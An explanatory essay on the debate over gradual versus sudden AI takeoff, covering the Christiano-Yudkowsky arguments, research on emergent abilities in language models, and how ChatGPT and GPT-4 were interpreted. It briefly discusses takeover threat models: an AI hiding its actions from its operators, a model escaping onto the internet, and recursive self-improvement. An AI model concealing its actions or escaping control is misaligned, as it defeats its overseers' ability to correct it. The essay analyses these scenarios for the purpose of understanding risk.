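# How AI developments since 2022 have been read as evidence for gradual or sudden takeoff

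## What gradual and sudden takeoff meant before ChatGPT

In writing about artificial intelligence, takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. People who expect a takeoff disagree about whether it will be gradual or sudden. In a gradual takeoff (also called "slow" or "soft"), weaker AI transforms the economy before the most powerful AI arrives. In a sudden takeoff ("fast", "hard" or "foom"), AI goes from modest effects to overwhelming ability in a short time, with little economic warning. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people on all sides have cited the same events as proof that they were right. Whether an event proves a side right depends on what each side had said before it happened.

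The speed of takeoff matters because it changes how people should prepare, as Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If takeoff is gradual, people can test AI systems that are still a little below human level, governments notice that something very big is happening, and the outcome depends on the usual messy competition among firms and states. If it is sudden, the conventional view may still be that powerful AI is thirty years away just before it arrives. Safety methods then have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever builds the first system controls the whole process.

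*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff in late 2008. Hanson expected AI to develop as industry had, through a series of inventions such as gears, steam engines and railways, with no single moment at which industrialisation happened. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built roughly human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own work would take it to superintelligence in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. The AI's work would contribute through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If each gain makes the next one come faster, the result is an intelligence explosion. Hanson also thought that the first roughly human-like AIs would be uploaded human brains, and his version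 of the gradual view lost ground to a newer one as machine learning advanced faster than brain uploading.

### Christiano's output test

The newer version came from Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) stated the gradual view as a testable prediction that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it doubled over any one-year interval, and over eight years before it doubled over two.

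The four-year doubling must be "complete", meaning that it ends before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise the prediction could never fail, because in an economy that only grows, any four-year window around a one-year doubling also shows a doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 per cent. Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore includes several years of growth faster than any the world economy as a whole has yet had, even before the one-year doubling begins.

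Christiano's reasoning was largely commercial. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make and nearly as useful, so when many people are trying, somebody makes the worse version first. Suppose a company can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half that sum to train an AI that could merely transform the world, since they would have had six months of absurd profits. He applied the same reasoning to military power and to self-improvement, expecting AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is very good at it.

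Christiano insisted that gradual takeoff means larger effects sooner, because the word "slow" suggests the opposite. He thought the main disagreement was about the years before superintelligent AI exists. On the gradual view, AI does far more in those years than on the sudden view, and by the time the most powerful systems emerge, the world has already become strange and people have noticed. Yudkowsky thought this framing was disingenuous, because "sooner" means sooner relative to superintelligence. Counted from 2021, people who expected gradual takeoff usually expected the big effects later than he did. Both statements are true, and the difference between them has confused readers ever since.

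### Yudkowsky's reply

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line on a chat server and then argued with him. They published the transcript that November. Yudkowsky assumed that powerful AI would have precursors and that people would be able to identify them in hindsight. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, it was almost critical but produced no net power worth mentioning. Physics is continuous, but the changes people care about may not look smooth to them as they happen.

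Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it directly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Somebody later finds the right quantity to plot, and the graph shows the same rate of progress throughout, but the jump from 66 to 200 still surprised the people who lived through it.

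Yudkowsky's deeper objection to Christiano's argument was that a precursor with 95 per cent of a technology does not have 95 per cent of its effects, or even 10 per cent. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing yet, while one that can hide everything may act. Regulation also limits the effects of partial progress. On his account, designing a vaccine already takes about a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. He expected the world economy to keep growing at its usual rate, something like 5 per cent a year, until an AI arrived that could bypass the bureaucracy altogether, at which point everybody would die. Because he predicted smooth output figures,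 they are not by themselves evidence against his view.

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent was the human being. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have but far less than a tenth of the effect on the planet. Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for reproduction rather than usefulness, so small changes that would have made them much better at technology went untried. AI companies look for usefulness directly and make such changes as soon as they can. Alexander compared evolution here to a firm that designs brilliant products but has no sales department, then goes from selling nothing to selling millions in the week it hires one. Yudkowsky replied that evolution adds a few genes at a time, so if it produced general intelligence that way, there must be some designs for which a small change brings a large gain. This seems to show that such jumps are possible,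 but it leaves open how likely they are when thousands of engineers are looking for the same improvements for profit. Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee case should not carry much weight.

The two men also argued about a case within AI, the game of Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players years before most people expected it. In a conversation with Cotra a week after the first exchange, Christiano cited a record of Go programs improving by about one "stone" (a unit of playing strength) a year from 1980 to 2015, and put AlphaZero, DeepMind's later system, some five or six years ahead of that trend. Yudkowsky asked whether stones were a fair unit, or whether somebody had picked them afterwards because they made progress look more gradual. Christiano said that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, but he redid the calculation in Elo points, the rating system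 that chess players use. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and the old rate was about 200 points a year, so Go programs had made sixteen years of progress in five. After adjusting for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead of schedule, which he agreed was much more than five.

The size of the jump roughly doubled when the unit changed, which supports Yudkowsky's warning about well-chosen graphs. But Christiano's explanation for the jump did not depend on the unit. Hardly anybody had spent money on computer Go until DeepMind put a large team on it, and he would expect jumps in neglected fields. In fields where companies already invest heavily, most of the easy gains are gone. He described the difference as one between "innovation" and "industry", and thought deep learning was turning into an industry. Yudkowsky thought that even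 with a trillion dollars flowing into AI, the system that mattered could be an odd prototype from outside the mainstream, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was to the travel business of its day. Much of the dispute is about whether the approach that leads to the most powerful AI will already have attracted heavy investment by the time somebody builds that AI.

### Arrival, jumps and duration

Arguments about takeoff tend to conflate three questions. The first is when powerful AI will arrive, and forecasts of this are called timelines. The second is whether progress jumps. A jump, or discontinuity, is a rise well above the earlier trend on the same measure, so the answer can differ from one measure to another, as it did with Go. The third is how long AI will take to go from about as able as people to far beyond them, which is takeoff speed in the strict sense.

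Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 conversations, later described how people could agree on when advanced AI will arrive and still disagree about how fast technology would change. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On the fast view, AI then improves itself beyond recognition within months, and technology that would have taken people centuries follows in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but this requires robots, factories and chips too, so physical technology speeds up earlier and the transformation takes some years. Many sceptics think research would go modestly faster, or would keep up its old pace instead of stagnating.

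"Slow takeoff" has had more than one meaning. According to AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days. What Christiano called slow is mostly Bostrom's moderate, so someone who says slow takeoff has won may mean it in either Christiano's sense or Bostrom's.

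The timing of powerful AI and the speed of takeoff are not wholly independent, though. If powerful AI comes very early, the economy will not have had time to double first. Christiano said in 2021 that his prediction would be wrong if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025, by which he meant an AI engineering the solar system, not just things feeling crazy. Cotra likewise noted that people who expect a slower takeoff probably expect it to start later. Evidence that powerful AI will arrive sooner can therefore also shift the odds on takeoff speed, but only with a further argument connecting the two.

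People most often confuse whether progress jumps with how long it takes. A curve can be extremely steep without any jumps. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point on it is close in height to the points a millimetre away. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress is continuous, but AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and is significantly superhuman within a year after that.

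Feedback makes a smooth process steep, and Yudkowsky's best physical example of this was a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If a pile starts with a million neutrons and each produces 0.999 successors on average, about 45 remain after 10,000 generations. Raising that average to 1.001, an increase of about 0.2%, results in about 22 billion. Yudkowsky believed that self-improving AI would cross a similar threshold, and that it might take a month, or an hour, to go from being mediocre at improving itself to being great at it.

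Christiano also expected rapid acceleration. He imagined AI that makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then perhaps six months until it doubles the speed again, then three months, and so on. Taken literally, these halving intervals add up to one year, by the end of which the speed would be infinite, though something would intervene before then. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about where the process starts. Christiano thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were and a doubling still took around a year. He could not see why it should make no progress at all and then double every few seconds. Hanson had allowed for great acceleration as well. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fitted two million years of world output with three modes of growth, hunting, farming and industry, each over a hundred times faster than the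 one before. A fourth mode in the same proportion would double the economy about every three months.

A smooth curve can fail Christiano's test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into what AI produces and everything else. AI's share can grow steadily for years but stay too small to raise total output noticeably until shortly before it takes over. In a reply to that post, Christiano worked out roughly where the boundary between gradual and sudden takeoff lies. If AI output adds to human output and triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output, since the total then rises from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced next to nothing and the total was about 1, so with a little ordinary growth the economy has just doubled over four years, and takeoff counts as gradual. If AI output instead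 quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only half of human output. In the four years before that, the total has grown by only about half, or by two-thirds if human output grows at 3 per cent a year, so takeoff counts as sudden even though AI output grew just as smoothly.

Christiano accepted the point. He had previously put the probability of sudden takeoff, as defined by his own test, at about 30 per cent. In the same reply he raised it to 40 to 50 per cent, with nearly all of that on cases close to the boundary and less than 10 per cent on an AI that comes more or less out of nowhere. His test is useful for judging whether changes in the economy would give several years' warning, but not for judging whether AI research itself proceeds by jumps.

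### Who held which view

Safety researchers who expected gradual takeoff still feared it. Filan (2021) interviewed Christiano, who by then had run OpenAI's language-model alignment team and moved to the Alignment Research Center, about how AI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival or whole future. Christiano told Yudkowsky, in a conversation that Christiano and colleagues published, that the danger was nearly independent of takeoff speed. He thought that building new competitors with different goals was an easy way to lose control of the future, and that only deliberate effort would avoid it. In his view, a sudden takeoff mainly makes it more useful to prepare in advance.

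Yudkowsky spoke for safety advocates who expected sudden takeoff. They saw speed as a large part of the danger, because AI "hits harder, faster, gets too strong to be adjusted". Even so, he told Christiano that everybody would still die if AI developed gradually. The two camps disagreed about takeoff, but both were worried about AI.

Accelerationists want people to develop AI as fast as possible. They include the online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which took shape in 2022. Those who cite gradual progress find it reassuring, because they think that if AI improves step by step, people can correct each mistake before the next step and institutions can keep up. They accept Christiano's forecast but not his conclusion. Their argument also assumes that the important faults show up early and that the steps come slowly enough for institutions to react, though the four years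 in which his forecast has the world economy doubling is not a long time for a legislature.

Some people doubted that any takeoff would come. A writer at Econlib, an economics website, agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and from many places at once, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all. The writer added that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. Cotra suspects that many of the people who are unworried today expect something called "artificial general intelligence" within a few years but a very slow takeoff, or none. They think this AI will keep economic growth at 2 per cent, or perhaps add half a point. Such a person and Christiano might both call the latest AI model one more gradual improvement, but mean nearly opposite things.

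### What each side ruled out in advance

The tool for judging claims of vindication is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation on one view divided by its probability on the other. It measures how far the observation should move the odds between them. Christiano gave an example in the comments under the 2021 transcript. Suppose he gives some event a 4 per cent chance and Yudkowsky gives it 12 per cent. If it happens, the ratio is 12 to 4, and a reader who thought the two views equally likely should now favour Yudkowsky's by three to one. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 96 to 88 in Christiano's favour, or about 1.09, which barely moves the odds. With eight independent bets on those terms, Christiano's odds roughly double if none of the events occurs, and Yudkowsky's improve by a factor of about 1.6 if exactly one does.

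An event consistent with one side's view is evidence for it only to the extent that the other side thought the event less likely. In 2021 the two men spent hours looking for events before takeoff that they would predict differently, and the differences they could agree on were mostly economic. Codex, in the table below, was OpenAI's new code-writing model.

| Observation before takeoff | Christiano's gradual view | Yudkowsky's sudden view |
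|---|---|---|
| World output doubles over four years, with no one-year doubling yet | Predicted | As good as ruled out |
| World output grows 10 per cent in a year because of AI | Very likely | Hard to see happening, but allowed |
| Investors put trillions of dollars into AI research | Predicted | "Pretty darn prohibited" |
| Codex starts small and its value then doubles every year or so | Predicted | Allowed |
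| Codex stagnates for five years | No great surprise | Allowed |
| Codex leaps within two years and programmers everywhere adopt it | A surprise, if its value jumps | Allowed |
| A firm spends $1 billion on a new AI product and is soon earning $100 billion a year | As good as ruled out | Not expected, because regulation would slow the sales |
| A cheap prototype with no profitable forerunner becomes overwhelmingly powerful | As good as ruled out | Allowed, and likelier if powerful AI comes early |

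The right-hand column rules out few developments. Yudkowsky did commit himself on trillions of dollars of investment and on the four-year doubling, but he left almost everything else before the end open. He said that he would have no right to feel very surprised whichever way Codex went, and that he would be mildly surprised if AI were a big business in 2031 and still lacked general intelligence. He also said that a romantic chatbot industry worth a hundred billion dollars might appear along the way. He summarized his view as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". His confident claims concerned what happens once an AI has passed the threshold, and he compared the period before it to turbulence in the lower atmosphere. A theory that predicts little about that period can still be correct about what follows, but events in that period can do little to confirm it. Christiano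 objected with some heat when Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 had caught people with gradual views "flatfooted". He asked which prediction had failed and which would fail next.

The evidence is also too thin for gradualists to claim much. If steady improvement is likely on both views, each further year of it is weak evidence for either. Someone who gives some probability to stagnation, steady growth and sudden leaps should still be a little surprised, as Christiano said, "each time the boring thing happens", and these small updates add up. Several good years for a coding assistant might double the odds on gradual takeoff, but no single product launch could.

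Christiano and Yudkowsky found one question with a date, which was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The larger economic questions had no date, and world output has yet to double on either of Christiano's schedules. Those questions could also produce evidence for Christiano earlier than for Yudkowsky. Ten per cent growth that was plainly due to AI would have supported Christiano as soon as the figures came out, and Yudkowsky said he would happily admit that it looked like the start of Christiano's story. The absence of such growth could support Yudkowsky only once takeoff had begun. When asked what might support his own view before then, Yudkowsky said somebody might declare him right six months before the end.

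## Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly with scale, 2022–2024

The argument over Go was partly about which unit to plot, and from 2022 researchers had much the same argument about language models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Developers had found that they could improve these models by scaling them up, which means training them with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), more text and more computing power. With scale, the models' average error in predicting text, called the loss, fell along a smooth curve. On some tasks, though, small models failed completely and a larger one succeeded, with no sign in the small models' scores that it would.

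*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered dozens of cases, mostly from other people's experiments. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. Scores stay close to random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above chance. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few worked examples and then answers a new question without further training.

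| Task | Model family | Parameters when the ability appeared | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
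| Maths word problems, with the steps written out | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These thresholds depend on the model family as well as the task. LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters for simple arithmetic that GPT-3 managed with 13 billion. On 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 scored close to chance with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data as one possible reason.

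Of these cases, Word in Context best supports people who expect surprises. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on this task, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault and proposed training a different kind of model of about the same size. Google then built a much larger model of the same kind as GPT-3, and it could do the task. The developers were well informed and their explanation was plausible, but it turned out to be wrong.

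### How all-or-nothing scoring can make a jump

Wei and colleagues had already suggested that the scoring might be partly responsible for the jumps. Many of the tests used exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers was improving even while their scores stayed near chance. They thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions, where there are no steps to get partly right.

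Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned that suspicion into a testable theory. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. For a 30-token answer, this gives the following:

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens expected in 30 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
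|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The middle column falls steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the effect worse. At 0.80 per token, about one answer in 800 is perfect, so a model would score zero on a 100-question test nearly nine times in ten and appear to have no ability at all. Multiple-choice scoring is even more abrupt. With two options, a model goes from wrong to right when its probability for the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

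Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the independence assumption is false, but they could test its predictions. They gave four GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Under exact match, the longer answers showed the familiar jump. The improvement was smooth when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of token changes, additions and deletions needed to correct an answer. With a larger test, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. However, the four models had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the results could miss abrupt changes within the 26-fold gap between the two largest.

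They next checked the jumps that Wei had listed for BIG-Bench and found that over 92 per cent occurred under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those scores. In a better test, they rescored the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had jumped and found that the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

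In the last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues did the reverse and created apparent emergent abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks whose accuracy at recognising handwritten characters rose smoothly with size. When they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a set correctly, the smooth curve became a jump. This shows that the choice of score can produce the whole effect, but not that it produced every published case. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged this and allowed that some abilities might really appear abruptly.

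Christiano had come close to this explanation in late 2021, when he described spikes in the abilities of language models as basically measurement artefacts in the comments under his debate with Yudkowsky. That later proved a good description of a large share of the arithmetic cases.

### What OpenAI forecast about GPT-4

If abilities improve smoothly under the right measure, developers should be able to predict them before they train a model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described two attempts. The first was to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted a curve to smaller models trained the same way, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve had the form L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is compute, b is negative and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI made the forecast shortly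 after training began, without using any results from the run, and the final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

The second forecast was about a task closer to what people want a model to do. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published curve, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were nearly as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

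OpenAI could do this because it gave the small models many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a measurable pass rate, even if an ordinary test would score it at zero. This supports Schaeffer's point about the size of tests. But OpenAI also had to leave out any problem that a small model never solved, and the word "emergent" was coined for such problems.

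The GPT-4 Technical Report acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task that involves judging whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline. OpenAI also did not report a forecast for the exam results that greatly helped GPT-4's public reception, such as its score in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth.

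### Whether loss predicts abilities

Soon after the mirage paper came out, Wei replied to the sceptics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that giving 37 partial credit for being closer than −2.591 does not help test whether the model can add. He accepted that a smooth substitute score would be very valuable if it let researchers forecast the score they care about, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. He also gave counterexamples, including a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the loss itself had a large kink. He thought some behaviour could be predicted using a thousandth of the compute, while other behaviour could not be predicted even with half.

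Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). She considered the abilities still unpredictable because the mirage paper did not explain how to tell in advance which scores would rise abruptly, or when. This seems right, since Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that the jumps were less sharp than they looked, which does not by itself make them predictable.

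*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is the most careful test of the connection between loss and ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss did equally well, whether they had reached it through size or longer training. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were school and professional exams and maths word problems, models of every size scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

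Du and colleagues tested whether the scoring method caused the pattern by replacing accuracy on the exams with the probability that the model gave to the right option. The flat stretch and the bend remained. The Brier score started to improve before the threshold, but they gave this less weight because a model can improve its Brier score without understanding the task better, just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers.

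This result gives some support to both sides. Scores rise gradually past the threshold rather than jumping. But the 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained on up to 500 billion tokens all stayed close to chance on those four tests, so a researcher who had only those models would have had no reason to expect the rise. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to one dataset and one tokenizer, so it can't be applied to another company's model.

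Later research has mostly examined why loss is an unreliable guide. Schaeffer returned to the problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong answers. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.20 to 0.30 while its probability for one wrong answer rises from 0.10 to 0.35, the model now gets the question wrong even though it has learned something. To predict its score, researchers also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that average loss counts every token equally, although some tokens matter far more than others to any given ability.

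*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds that loss correlates with performance to a surprising degree, but that the relationship is "far from absolute". If a curve has a break, results from small models can't tell us about performance beyond the break. Some breaks may be real, even if others are only apparent. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the mirage argument and so uses continuous measures, but still reports discontinuous behaviour.

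Developers can predict a model's loss much better than they can predict what it will be able to do. By 2026, how well they could predict abilities depended largely on how much of the training they could hold fixed. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same mix of data have similar abilities at the same loss, even when their internal designs differ, but the relationship between loss and ability varies greatly between tasks, and ability sometimes falls as loss improves. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly reports that accuracy often follows a simple law in controlled experiments but frequently departs from it under realistic conditions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of performance on particular tasks as a challenge, and the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)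 presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### What people concluded about takeoff

People who expected gradual progress took up the mirage paper at once. In March 2023, more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, partly because of their "emergent capabilities". Stanford HAI, part of the university where the research was done, told readers in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that they need not worry about stumbling onto human-level AI. In the same article, Schaeffer said that if such AI emerged, "we should be able to see it coming".

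Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, went further in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024). His children, aged five and three, had tried to trick him at hide-and-seek and done it badly, and he expected AI to learn deception just as slowly, leaving plenty of time to stop it. He cited the mirage paper as support and described AlphaGo's victory as the result of many years of gradual improvement, although even Christiano had found DeepMind's Go programs well ahead of the trend.

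Ng infers that abilities will arrive slowly over time from evidence that they improve smoothly with scale, but the mirage paper plots performance only against model size. PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. A developer who scales up by a factor of eight each time gives the public only a few widely spaced points on the curve, even if it is smooth between them. How long people have to react depends on how soon the next model follows and whether anyone is measuring the relevant abilities.

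People who expected sudden takeoff questioned how useful the smooth curves were. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* quoted the essayist Gwern, who had imagined asking a forecaster with a straight graph of loss which ability would come next, and at what loss a model could break into computers and escape onto the internet. The imagined forecaster could extend the line but couldn't answer either question. Others in the thread replied that researchers could predict when a model would reach a dangerous level if they had a good benchmark for hacking and a score that gave credit for partial success. The sceptics asked what such scores had ever predicted in advance, rather than explained afterwards.

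One commenter made a point close to Yudkowsky's old one about precursors, that people might be fine with an AI that can design 90 per cent of a pathogen but dead if it can design all of it. Exact match is the correct score in that case, because only a complete design is dangerous. Christiano's commercial argument assumes the opposite, that something slightly worse is usually nearly as useful. Both can be true of the same model, depending on how it is used. If a programmer reads every draft, three wrong tokens in 30 are a minor nuisance, and the model becomes more valuable with each mistake it stops making. If the model works alone and one mistake ruins the result, its value follows the last column of the 30-token table.

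The dispute bears on how AI's effects might build up, but it is weak evidence for either gradual or sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky had already allowed for smooth processes with sudden consequences, so a smooth loss curve was about as likely on his view as on Christiano's. Unforeseen abilities are also weak evidence against Christiano's view, because his forecast was about the economy, and a model's sudden success at adding three-digit numbers had almost no economic effect.

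Neither finding can settle the matter, for a more basic reason. In all of these experiments, people chose the models' sizes, gathered the data and paid for the computers. The graphs show how performance changes with compute, but not how quickly compute grows or whether AI is helping to supply it. Suppose developers increase training compute fourfold every year, so that a thousandfold increase takes five years. If AI then did enough of the work to raise that to sixteenfold a year, the same thousandfold increase would take two and a half years, but the graph of loss against compute would look the same. An entire intelligence explosion could therefore happen along a smooth scaling curve. The unusually fast fall in pretraining loss during 2026 is more relevant, because it is a change over time.

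Someone can therefore consistently expect steady progress until AI can do AI research by itself, and very rapid progress afterwards. Money and the supply of chips limit the pace before that point. Afterwards the AI's own speed matters too, and experiments on three-digit addition could not have measured that. Abilities that seem to appear suddenly are most closely connected to takeoff through reliability. If an AI has to get 30 steps of a research project right without help, an improvement from 95 to 99 per cent per step raises the share of projects it finishes from about one in five to three in four. If human researchers check each step and repair the failures, the same improvement saves them some work on a process that was already useful.

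## How ChatGPT and GPT-4 were read, 2022–2023

Few people outside AI research were following these scaling experiments when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. GPT-3 had taken about two years to attract a million users. ChatGPT took five days and had 100 million users within two months, according to Thompson's *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022). Public awareness of AI had jumped, though the models had changed much less.

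### What was on sale before ChatGPT

OpenAI's launch post (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. It then had people write sample conversations, playing both user and assistant, and rank alternative replies from the model. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its scores to train the chatbot further.

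Training of this kind mostly changes how a model presents what it can already do. Two days before ChatGPT, OpenAI began selling access to text-davinci-003, a related model that had similar training. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, who said that people preferred its answers although it was not "fundamentally more capable" than the model it was built on. By then, developers had had unrestricted access to GPT-3 for a year, according to the online encyclopedia EncycloSearch.

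| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI announces GPT-3 |
| 18 November 2021 | OpenAI opens GPT-3 to developers without restriction |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the default model for those developers |
| Early 2022 | The GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finishes training |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training |
| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003 goes on sale |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT opens to the public, free of charge |
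| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |

GPT-4 was a larger advance, as its bar exam result suggests, but the timing of its release made progress look faster than it was. The public saw two leaps in fifteen weeks, although OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 three months before ChatGPT came out, and nearly three years separated GPT-3 from GPT-4. As with Go, the size of the jump depends on the measure. The number of users rose steeply in December 2022, while the quality of the best available model rose much less.

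The reception also surprised OpenAI. Futurism reported that Leike later said it was "very difficult" to anticipate the real safety problems of such systems before people used them.

Public awareness is still relevant to takeoff because Christiano had expected people to notice AI well before the most powerful systems arrived. A hundred million people trying a chatbot fits his account only somewhat better than the sudden view, since Yudkowsky had allowed for a large chatbot industry. The timing is less reassuring for anyone who relies on gradual progress to provide a warning, because the model behind ChatGPT existed for most of a year before a free website brought it to the public's attention.

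### Yudkowsky before and after GPT-4

In early 2023 the hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, asked Yudkowsky whether ChatGPT was a big leap or an incremental step. In the episode's *Full Transcript*, he calls it a "commercialization" of a leap that had already happened in the laboratory. He says GPT-3 was the big advance, and he agrees with the gradualists that ChatGPT looked like a giant leap only to people who had never heard of its predecessors.

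He put the danger from ChatGPT itself at zero. Users kept finding prompts that got more out of it, but each discovery added only a little capability, and taking over the world would require far more. He hoped the technology would stall there or a generation later, but did not expect it to. His catastrophe scenario still began in a research laboratory, perhaps one that had just bought ten times as many chips or had finally got last year's algorithm working. The AI there would cross a threshold, most obviously by becoming able to write the next AI, and improvement would snowball. This scenario did not require ChatGPT to look any different, so ChatGPT could neither confirm nor refute it.

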